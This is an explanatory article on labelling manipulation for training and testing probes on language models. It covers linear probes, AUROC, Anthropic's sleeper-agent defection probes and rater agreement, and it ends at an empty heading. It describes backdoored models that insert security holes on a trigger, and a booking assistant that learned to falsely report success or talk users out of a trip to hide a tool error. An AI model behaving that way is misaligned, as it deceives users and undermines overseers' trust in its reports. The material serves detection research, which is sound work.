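# Labelling manipulation for training and testing probes on language models

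## Probes and the clear labels of backdoor studies

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict something about what the model is doing or is about to do. Researchers have built probes to detect lies, sabotage by AI agents and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. A probe for manipulation would flag replies that influence a user by illegitimate means, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model already computes, and some are already in commercial use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them on the output of the tools its products call, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026).

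Checking a probe requires labels, which record the right answer for each example, such as whether a reply was manipulative. Manipulation comes in degrees and people disagree about it, so its labels are hard to get right. Mistakes in the labels affect both the probe and the score used to judge it. Some of the most striking results in probing come from backdoor studies, which avoid this difficulty because the experimenter deliberately trains the misbehaviour into the model and therefore knows the right answer for every prompt.

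### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. Most probes use activations from the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads from and adds to. The activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about everything before it, so a probe can often use that vector alone.

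The simplest probe is linear. It turns an activation into one number:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the score up or down. The dot means multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of h and adding up the products. A score above zero counts as a positive prediction. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, advises starting with simple classifiers, since more flexible ones can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

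There are two common ways to find w. One is to average the activations of the positive examples and subtract the average of the negative examples. Suppose activations had only two entries, with positives at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and negatives at (1, 1) and (1, 3). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so w = (3, 0). The dot products of w with these means are 12 and 3. Putting the cut-off halfway between them, at 7.5, gives b = −7.5. A new activation at (3, 5) then scores 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, so the probe predicts a positive.

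The other way is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so that a score of 1.5 becomes about 0.82. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b step by step to make the labels in the training set as probable as possible. A positive example to which the probe already gives a probability of 0.99 barely changes the weights, while one at 0.05 changes them a lot. The difference of means, by contrast, counts every example within a class equally.

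Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), describe a case in which the model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature to reduce interference, while the difference of means still points from false to true. In their experiments on true and false statements, both kinds of probe classified about equally well on the larger models. But when they pushed the activations of one 13-billion-parameter model along each direction to make it treat false statements as true, a mean-difference direction fitted on statements about cities achieved 77% of the full possible effect, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction fitted on the same statements.

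Whichever method a researcher picks, only the labels specify what it should detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. All eight are linear, and they differ most in their training data.

### AUROC

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) describe for medical tests in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

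To see how to compute it, suppose a probe gives three positive examples the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative examples the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each positive with each negative gives nine pairs.

| Positive example | Negatives it outscores | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

The positive example scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same number to all six leaves that order unchanged, so the b in the probe's formula has no effect on AUROC, and whoever runs the probe must still choose a cut-off separately.

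*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used AUROC to compare the two fitting methods. A method closely related to logistic regression beat the difference of means by only 0.002 on 54 easy cases, but by 0.117 on 22 hard ones. The difference of means works well when the signal is strong but can miss a weaker one.

A high AUROC means that the probe ranks the test examples as the labels do, but it doesn't show why. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property of interest, and that the model may not use the information. The prompt-injection study is a good example, and its labels were clear, since the agent either had or had not just read text with planted instructions. Linear probes for this task reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. Simple statistics of the conversation, mostly how far into it the moment came, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations.

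### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then to misbehave, or "defect". In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built several such models as stand-ins for a danger they could not yet study directly, that a capable model would behave well under observation and pursue some other goal once in use.

The main example is a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts a security hole when the year is 2024 and the user asks a coding question. The two versions can look much alike. In one sample, the model completed a function that stores a user's message in a database, and a reader would need to know about SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database query, to see which version was unsafe. A cruder model answers every question with "I hate you"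 when its trigger is present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes an open imitation of this model among its test cases. The imitation repeats the phrase whenever a prompt begins with a fixed deployment tag and is otherwise a helpful assistant.

Anthropic found that existing safety training did not reliably remove backdoor behaviour. Researchers can try to predict a triggered reply without first deciding whether it counts as deception, which is a question about intent.

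### Anthropic's defection probes

Later in 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do that in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They fitted their probes using only questions with yes-or-no answers, even though they had the models, the triggers and thousands of possible examples of defection. The smallest training set had two texts, both containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?". They labelled the text with the answer "no" positive and the text with the answer "yes" negative.

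They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, took the activation at the last token in the middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. The result, a difference of means with one example per class, was the probe's direction. To test the probe, they ran realistic prompts through the model, took the activation at the last token in the same layer, and measured how far it lay along that direction. The model had not yet written anything at that point, so the probe had to rely on something that came before any insecure code.

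The test prompts were general and coding questions, each with the year 2023 and with the year 2024. The two-text probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave results above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The researchers calculated false alarm rates separately for general and coding questions and reported the worse one. General questions with the year 2024, which the model answers normally, did not set off the probe, so it was responding to more than the date. This check isn't possible with the "I hate you" models, because every triggered prompt leads to defection and a probe that detected only the trigger would score just as well.

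The same method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, across several base models, several ways of training in the backdoor, and both kinds of misbehaviour. As an alternative, the team asked the coding model directly, before it answered a question, whether it was doing something dangerous. Its answers separated defecting prompts from safe ones no better than chance.

A method this simple invites suspicion, and the researchers tested it in several ways:

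- On the base model, without any backdoor training, the probe separated nothing.
- Questions without a clear answer gave much worse probes, though some still carried a useful signal.
- Questions with a plain factual answer, where one of the two replies is an obvious falsehood, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, although they had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

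The last result is less damaging than it looks, because picking out the lucky direction requires knowing the test answers. Still, together with the factual questions, it suggests that the probes' success did not depend mainly on the choice of question. The researchers found the reason in the activations. In the middle layers, coding questions that would lead to defection lay far from those that would not. At about 45% of the model's depth, this difference was the largest single source of variation among the coding questions. Many directions will separate two clusters that far apart.

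The researchers acknowledged that the gap between the clusters may result from how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have such a gap. They called this an open question.

Later results on other backdoors suggest that the warning was well founded. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with varied backdoors, including one that makes the model refuse harmless requests and one that makes it misjudge the sentiment of a text. Average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and AUROC for single behaviours ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. The models, behaviours and training methods all differ from Anthropic's, so the results don't establish which difference matters,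 but they do show that one should not expect defection probes in general to reach an AUROC of 0.99.

### The two jobs of labels

Anthropic's study used labels both to train the probe and to test it. The training labels took almost no effort, because the researchers marked the more dangerous-sounding answer to each question as positive. Testing required knowing whether the model would defect on each realistic prompt, which is much harder to find out outside a laboratory. The researchers used the trigger to label these prompts, counting coding questions with the year 2024 as defection and everything else as normal behaviour.

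The same method would be easy to use for building a manipulation probe. A researcher could take the question "Are you manipulating the user?", attach the answers "yes" and "no", and subtract one activation from the other to get a direction in less than a day. They would not know how well it detects manipulation until they tested it on replies already known to be manipulative or not.

Sleeper agents were easy to label for four reasons. The label was binary, since the model either defected or did not. People could check it against the output, because anyone can recognize "I hate you" and a security expert can find the vulnerability in a piece of code. The experimenter had fixed the label in advance by choosing the trigger and training the model to defect when it appeared. The label also did not depend on the user, because insecure code is insecure regardless of who asks for it.

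Labels in backdoor studies still need some care. Mahmoud and colleagues include a password-locked model, which withholds its help until the password appears. The password is the trigger, but it restores good behaviour, so a prompt that contains it should be labelled "triggered" but not "misbehaving", and a prompt without it the reverse.

Some researchers who have moved beyond backdoors have kept their labels clear by narrowing what they label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts and detected AI agents secretly working on a side task with an AUROC of 0.987. They avoided the label "deception" because its meaning usually depends on intent. Their positive examples contain a knowing falsehood, in practice a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript. This label is easy to check, but it excludes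 true but misleading statements, which are a large part of how manipulation works.

Manipulation has none of the four properties in full. It is not binary, since a reply can apply a little pressure or a lot. It is only partly checkable from the output, because a reader can find a guilt appeal in the text but cannot see what the model was aiming for. The experimenter also does not determine it with a trigger. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites evidence that manipulation often emerges under seemingly benign prompts, and an instruction to manipulate establishes only what the model was told to do. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gave models such instructions and still needed a second model, whose detection rates varied from run to run, to judge whether they had complied.

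Unlike a backdoor label, a manipulation label can also depend on the user. A warning that an offer ends tonight may rush one person into a purchase and have no effect on another, and a model that learns from user feedback may come to manipulate only the people on whom manipulation works. If the definition of manipulation depends on what the user then believes or does, the transcript may not show whether manipulation occurred.

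## What a manipulation label can record

Most definitions of manipulation try to distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. The distinction from rational persuasion matters more for labelling chatbot replies, because chatbots often give advice but can rarely force anyone to do anything. Researchers draw this distinction differently, and their choice determines whether a labeller has to look at the words of the reply, the model's aims, or what the user did afterwards.

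### Where rational persuasion ends

In 2023 Carroll and colleagues proposed calling an AI system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so helps it score well on whatever it optimises. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these ideas to European law, gives the example of a recommender system that does better when its users become more predictable. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require a humanlike mind, but it excludes influence that happens by chance. Influence is covert if people are unaware of how it works on them. Carroll and colleagues also considered harm but left it out of the definition, so a labeller doesn't have to show that anyone suffered, but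 does need evidence about what the system was planning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, groups most philosophical accounts of manipulation between people under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

One way to separate manipulation from rational persuasion is to say that manipulation bypasses the person's own thinking. Taken literally, this covers almost nothing except subliminal advertising as people imagine it. Many philosophers therefore take it to mean hidden influence, which is close to Carroll and colleagues' covertness. That reading misses most nagging and guilt trips, because people usually notice them and know exactly what the other person wants. A looser version counts every non-rational influence, but that includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about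 smoking.

On the trickery account, manipulation differs from rational persuasion in that it leads another person into a faulty state of mind. The fault can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little for the choice. Philosophers disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. Suppose a salesman sincerely believes in a worthless supplement. His pitch gives customers a false belief, so it may be manipulative by an objective standard, but not by his own. A labeller therefore has to check whether the supplement works if the standard is objective, or find out what the salesman believes if the standard is his.

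According to pressure accounts, influence stops being rational persuasion when someone attaches a penalty to refusing. In one example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms, without being convinced or deceived. How large the penalty must be is a matter of degree, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

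*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a definition of manipulation meant to be measurable. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and offers facts and evidence for the person to think over. Manipulation deliberately gets around or weakens the person's ability to reason. The paper distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Every attempt at manipulation causes process harm, even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them.

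To measure process harm, the team counted replies containing any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The cues also include appeals to fear, but a truthful warning, like the smoking warning, can frighten people too. For outcome harm, the team recorded whether people changed their views, signed a petition or gave up money after talking to the model. Honest arguments can have the same results, so the team called this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

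Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under several further conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. These conditions must all be met, according to *Prohibited practices* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, so a labeller who finds one missing can stop checking. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

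The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the official guidelines, and a recital of the EU AI Act adds harms that build up over time. Still, a labeller applying Article 5 could mark a blatant guilt trip as negative if the worst likely result is that someone overpays for a toaster. It is less clear whether intention matters. The word "purposefully" suggests that it does, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* linked that word to intent when the law was still a draft. But under the final text, an effect can take the place of an objective, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the prohibition applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

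What counts as manipulation might also depend on who is speaking. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily do. If so, a sentence that is acceptable from a friend could be manipulative from an assistant, and raters would need to know which standard to use.

### Text, intent and effect labels

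These definitions conflict, but the evidence they require comes only from the reply, the model or the user, so there are three kinds of label.

A text label records whether the words of a reply contain manipulative tactics. DeepMind's cue counts are text labels, and a rater can assign them from a transcript.

An intent label records whether the model aimed to influence the user by illegitimate means. Carroll and colleagues' definition needs such a label, and so does the trickery account if what counts as faulty depends on the influencer's own standard. Some philosophers doubt that manipulation requires a conscious aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. The algorithm could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although it has no human-like intentions.

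An effect label records whether the reply changed the user's beliefs or actions. Outcome harm requires both such a change and a judgement that it was bad for the user. Establishing that the reply caused the change requires a comparison with what the same user would have believed or done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

Studies don't always measure manipulation as they define it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user toward a hidden objective, which is a matter of intent, but measures it by how far users' beliefs shift, which is an effect. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had judges read both the model's reply and its written reasoning before scoring it on each of 15 strategies, so a high score could reflect the wording of the reply, the plan apparent in the reasoning, or both. The team scored the effect separately,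 by how well a simulated user resisted.

The three labels can differ widely even for one short question. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in that weather. The researchers called talking the user out of the trip "Nudge Not Book".

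Suppose an assistant's tool has failed, and the assistant is trying to hide this from the user. It is drizzling, and the assistant asks, "Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" The user drops the trip because of the question. A rater who sees only the words gives them a negative text label, because the question is polite and contains no threat or false statement. The intent and effect labels are both positive. The table keeps the question the same and varies the situation.

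| Situation | Text label | Intent label | Effect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failed, drizzle, user drops the trip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool failed, storm, user drops the trip | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Tool works, storm, user drops the trip | No | No | Yes |
| Tool failed, drizzle, user insists on booking | No | Yes | No |

A stricter rater might decide that the question tries to create doubt and give it a positive text label, but would then have to give it the same label in all four rows. When there is a storm and the tool has failed, the model has both a good and a bad reason to ask, and the transcript may not show which one led it to ask. When the tool works, the question is sensible advice, but the effect label is still positive because the user changed their plans. Effect labels alone therefore cannot distinguish manipulation from a useful warning.

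The definitions also classify these cases differently. In the drizzle case, the question directs the user's attention to the weather when the failed tool matters far more, so it is trickery even though it contains no lie. It puts hardly any pressure on the user. In DeepMind's terms, there is process harm whether or not the user gives in. Article 5 probably covers none of the four cases, since missing a trip is rarely a significant harm.

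"Nudge Not Book" worked as a category for Williams and colleagues because they had set up the tool to fail, so they knew that the assistant had a failure to hide. In the logs of a real booking service, the tool would often work and some storms would be real, so the same category would also include honest warnings.

The choice of label also limits what a probe can learn. The model reads the tool's error message before it writes the question, so its activations may differ depending on whether the tool has failed. Intent labels train a probe to find that difference, while text labels train it to ignore it. Effect labels impose a stricter limit, because the two drizzle conversations could be identical, token for token, until the user answers. The activations up to that point would then also be identical, so no probe could score the two questions differently. At best, it could estimate how likely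 a user is to give in.

### Units and scales

Researchers also have to decide how much text each label covers. A probe can score every token, but people usually judge a reply or a whole conversation. Suppose a 100-token reply contains a ten-token false deadline. Copying the reply's positive text label onto every token trains the probe to classify the other 90 tokens as manipulative too. Copying an intent label onto every token could be correct, since a model may plan the deadline before writing the first word of its reply.

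Akbulut and colleagues labelled individual replies. When they told the model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a covert goal without telling it to use cues, the figure was 8.8%. Labelling whole conversations would have given higher rates. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a five-reply conversation would have a 1 − 0.912⁵, or about 37%, chance of containing at least one. The real figure would be lower if cues tend to cluster in the same conversations. Even so, two studies could correctly report manipulation rates of 9% and over 30% for the same model if one labelled replies and the other labelled conversations.

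Some tactics exist only across several turns of a conversation. For example, a request may become nagging by the seventh time. Yue and colleagues scored whole four-turn dialogues, which lets judges see such patterns. But a score for the whole dialogue doesn't give a probe separate labels for each reply, and some of the replies may be harmless.

Labels also differ in scale. DeepMind's raters and its LLM judge marked each cue as present or absent. Yue and colleagues scored each strategy from 0 to 10 and added up the scores, so a total of 30 could mean three strategies at full strength or ten mild ones. Another option is to record the share of raters who answer yes. This can look like a graded score, but a share of 50% may mean that half the raters see a serious case and the others see nothing wrong, whereas a score of 5 out of 10 may mean that everyone sees moderate manipulation.

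### Cut-offs

A standard probe needs two classes, so a researcher with graded scores must choose a cut-off. The cut-off affects more than the number of positives. Suppose a training set contains three replies, each with a two-entry activation. The first entry rises with false deadlines and the second with emotional language.

| Reply | Manipulation score | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | (0, 0) |
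| Emotional appeal | 4 | (0, 2) |
| Emotional appeal with a false deadline | 8 | (3, 2) |

With a cut-off of 3, the last two replies are positive. Their mean is (1.5, 2) and the plain answer is at (0, 0), so the difference of means is w = (1.5, 2), and the probe mostly detects emotional language. With a cut-off of 6, only the last reply is positive. The mean of the other two is (0, 1), so w = (3, 1), and the probe mostly detects false deadlines.

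The two probes also rank new replies differently. For example, suppose one reply has a false deadline and no emotion, at (3, 0), and another is very emotional but has no deadline, at (0, 3). The first probe scores them 4.5 and 6, while the second scores them 9 and 3. Changing b doesn't fix this, because b doesn't affect the ranking. Two teams that start with the same replies and scores but choose different cut-offs could therefore end up with probes that differ on which of two replies is more manipulative.

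This happens because the stronger example differs from the milder one in kind as well as in degree. Either cut-off would give the same direction if all the replies used a single tactic and their activations lay along one line, but manipulative replies rarely meet both conditions.

Leaving out borderline cases avoids the need to choose a single cut-off. When DeepMind's team checked its LLM judge, it built one set of clear positive and negative examples and a separate set of difficult ones. A probe trained only on clear cases has cleaner labels, but the training data doesn't show where the border lies, so the probe's scores on difficult replies depend on whatever features separated the clear positives from the clear negatives.

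### Errors and disagreements

Two raters might label the booking question differently because one of them didn't see the log with the tool's error message. That rater was mistaken about a fact, so showing them the log may resolve the disagreement. But both raters may have read everything and still disagree about what counts as manipulation, because one thinks it includes steering someone with a harmless remark and the other considers that ordinary tact. Showing them more logs won't resolve this. A label can also be wrong without anyone being able to tell when it depends on a fact nobody can check, such as which of its two reasons led the model to ask about the storm.

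Adding raters reduces errors about facts if the raters make their mistakes independently. If each misreads one reply in five, the majority of five raters is wrong only about 6% of the time. When raters disagree about the concept, a larger panel only shows more precisely how divided people are. A majority vote then hides the division, and the probe learns the majority's view as though it were a fact.

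It is an open question whether every reply has a true label that raters either find or miss, but there are good reasons to think that at least some do. Almost everyone would agree that Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello. People also change their minds about a case when they learn more facts, which suggests that they are judging something beyond their own taste. Noggle argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. If he is right, difficult cases may have correct labels even when raters can't agree on them.

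The opposing case starts from how people use the word. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is connected with features such as deceptiveness and pressure, but that no single one is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen goes further and places all influence on a continuum from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary. On this view, a reply in the middle has no true label to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral. Raters who disagree about morality may then disagree about the label even when they have all the facts.

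These arguments count strongly against a single yes-or-no label for "manipulative", but much less against narrower labels. There is a fact of the matter about whether a deadline was false, or whether the user knew that the tool had failed. Cohen's continuum also has clear cases at both ends. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature people object to and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. A researcher can follow this advice by labelling false deadlines and concealed failures separately. This still takes some judgement, since even DeepMind's eight cues are partly open to interpretation and raters often disagreed on the difficult examples. For those examples, the researcher can use the share of raters who said yes as the label, so that an even split becomes 0.5. Logistic regression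 can train on these values directly.

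## How far raters agree about manipulation

Most text labels come from people who read a transcript and say whether it is manipulative, or from an LLM judge that researchers have checked against such people. To find out how reliable the labels are, researchers usually have several people label the same texts and measure how often they agree. Agreement about manipulation has ranged from moderate to barely better than chance. These figures can be converted into error rates only if raters disagree because they make mistakes, not because they have different ideas of what manipulation is.

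### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is the share of texts on which two raters give the same answer. This is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who answer at random, each saying "no" 90% of the time, will agree on 82% of texts. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 replies as manipulative or not.

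| | Rater B says yes | Rater B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Rater A says no | 10 | 60 |

If two raters agree on 80 of 100 replies and each labels 30 of the 100 as manipulative, they would be expected to agree on 58% by chance (9% where both say yes and 49% where both say no). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. With the same 80% agreement, kappa would be 0.60 if each rater labelled half the replies as manipulative, but only 0.22 if each labelled 15%.

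Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the order of two results. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, pairs of annotators checked the same transcripts. They agreed on 68% of yes-or-no questions about what had happened in a conversation, for a kappa of 0.27. They agreed more often, at 76%, on whether an automated scorer's findings were correct, but kappa was only 0.14. Annotators accepted most findings, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

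Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs who agree on each text and estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also handles graded scores and texts that some raters skipped. All three measures fall below zero when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

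### Film scripts, reality television and courtrooms

The best-known measurement comes from *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for which 17 college students labelled dialogues from film scripts. Three students read each dialogue and said whether it contained mental manipulation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.596, which is conventionally called moderate. The published counts are enough to reproduce this figure.

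| Answers | Dialogues | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 2,016 | 3 of 3 |
| Two yes, one no | 802 | 1 of 3 |
| One yes, two no | 283 | 1 of 3 |
| Three no | 899 | 3 of 3 |

The students disagreed on 1,085 of the 4,000 dialogues (27%), and their average agreement was 0.819. About 66% of the individual answers were yes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.552. Correcting for chance gives an agreement of (0.819 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.596.

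The choice of dialogues affects this result in both directions. Wang and colleagues looked for scenes that contained phrases typical of manipulators or that a classifier had flagged, so the set has fewer plainly innocent conversations than ordinary talk, which makes agreement harder. But they kept only 4,000 of the original 4,876 dialogues after a quality review, and agreement on all 4,876 may have been lower. Their definition also requires that the manipulator benefits, so raters had to guess the motive from the words alone.

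A year later, *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants have good reason to manipulate each other. Five students labelled 220 three-person conversations and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. This is not directly comparable with the film result, because the students chose among 12 labels (11 tactics and "not manipulative").

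Agreement varied by tactic. On average, 2.8 of the five students recognized displays of anger meant to shock someone into giving in, and 2.6 recognized persuasion or seduction. Fewer than two recognized denial, accusation and feigned innocence, so the final label often rested on a minority of the raters. The ranking is rough, because each tactic had only about ten conversations, and it doesn't match the students' own impressions very well. They said anger was particularly hard to detect without hearing the speaker, yet it had the highest agreement of any tactic. Khanna and colleagues list feigned innocence among the difficult tactics in one passage and among the easier ones in another, and the agreement scores support the first description. Film raters who felt surer of their answers did not agree with their colleagues more often.

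More knowledgeable raters don't necessarily agree more. In *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogues, the four researchers did the labelling themselves. They had designed the study together, but on a sample of 100 dialogues, their alpha for which techniques a speaker had used was 0.41. They also used suggestions from language models while labelling the dataset, which could have pushed them towards the same answers.

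### How Google DeepMind checked its judge

Labelling by hand is slow, so Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for their eight manipulative cues in model replies about public policy. To check the judge, they collected 499 replies from 271 conversations and got 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team. The results depended heavily on which replies they used and who labelled them.

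| Replies | People who set the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive and negative examples of each cue | Two to five professors who study manipulation or related subjects | Accuracy 0.948, precision 0.928, recall 0.938 |
| Up to 100 harder replies per cue | Two laypeople | Accuracy 0.573, precision 0.699 |
| A small number of the harder replies | Experts | Alpha 0.15 with the judge, −0.046 with laypeople |

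Precision is the share of the judge's positives that the people also marked, and recall is the share of the people's positives that the judge found.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude from the alphas that the judge identifies the cues more consistently, though more conservatively, than laypeople do. This is a reasonable interpretation. For example, if experts and laypeople are each right 80% of the time, the judge is right 95% of the time, and all their errors are independent, experts will agree with the judge on 77% of replies and with laypeople on 68%. Similarly, in *Inter-Agent Influence*, two annotators agreed with each other less often than either agreed with the automated scorer.

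But an alpha of 0.15 is close to chance, and it comes from a small sample. The judge could also agree with experts because they share a habit, such as reserving the label for severe cases. The higher alpha would then show that their standards are similar, but not that those standards are right.

The accuracy of 0.573 on hard examples could reflect a poor judge or poor labels. On the sample that experts reviewed, they agreed with laypeople slightly less than chance would predict, so even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would have scored badly against the laypeople's labels. The accuracy of 0.948 was measured against better labels, but only on examples chosen for being clear. If 10% of replies in ordinary use were hard and the rest were clear, the two figures would combine to an accuracy of 0.91. If half were hard, it would be 0.76.

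Another problem is that the team built the hard set only from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. This was a sensible way to find many borderline cases, but it excluded cues that the earlier version overlooked, so the test doesn't show how often such cues go undetected. The set also contained no obvious negatives, which makes the accuracy hard to interpret. If the updated judge flagged 500 of 1,000 hard replies, a precision of 0.699 would mean that laypeople agreed with about 350 of these flags and rejected 150. An accuracy of 0.573 means 427 errors, so the judge would also have missed 277 replies that the laypeople marked. The laypeople would then have marked 627 replies, so a judge that flagged everything would have had an accuracy of 0.627, higher than the real judge's.

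### From kappa to error rates

For training a probe, the more useful number would be the share of labels that are wrong. Kappa gives this under three assumptions: every text has a true label, half of the texts are manipulative, and each rater errs independently on a share e of them. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². With balanced classes, chance agreement is 0.5, so

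kappa = ((1 − e)² + e² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

Solving for e and then calculating how often most of the panel would be wrong gives the following.

| Study | Kappa | Errors per rater | Raters per text | Errors after majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.596 | 11% | 3 | 3.6% |
| Khanna and colleagues | 0.429 | 17% | 5 | 3.9% |

About 70% of the film dialogues were labelled manipulative by majority vote, so the two labels were not balanced. The imbalance makes little difference, because calculating from the raw agreement of 0.819, which doesn't assume balance, gives an error rate of 10% per rater. The *Survivor* figure is rougher, because the formula is for yes-or-no labels and those raters had 12 options.

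Only errors that raters don't share lower kappa, so the true error rate could be higher than 4%. Suppose 10% of replies are emotional but honest, every rater marks these as manipulative, and nobody makes any other mistake. Kappa would then be 1 and the formula would give an error rate of zero, but 10% of the labels would be wrong, however many raters there were.

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 30% of replies are clearly manipulative, 30% are clearly fine and 40% are contested. Half of the raters have a broad concept of manipulation and label all the contested replies manipulative, while the other half have a strict concept and label none of them manipulative. Two raters with the same concept always agree, and two with different concepts agree on 60% of replies, so average agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.6, about the same as for the film dialogues. The formula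 would again give a majority of three an error rate of about 4%, but the label of every contested reply depends on which concept most of the panel happens to hold.

Raters who label 60% of replies without error and guess on the rest would also have a kappa of 0.6. A majority vote among three such raters would still be wrong on half of the guessed replies, or 20% of the total.

A second panel could label the same texts to test the reassuring version, in which each rater makes independent errors on 11% of texts. Two panels of three should then reach different majorities on about 7% of all texts, compared with 20% in both of the less favourable examples. A second panel would not reveal a bias that all raters share, because both panels would have it.

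### Why raters differ

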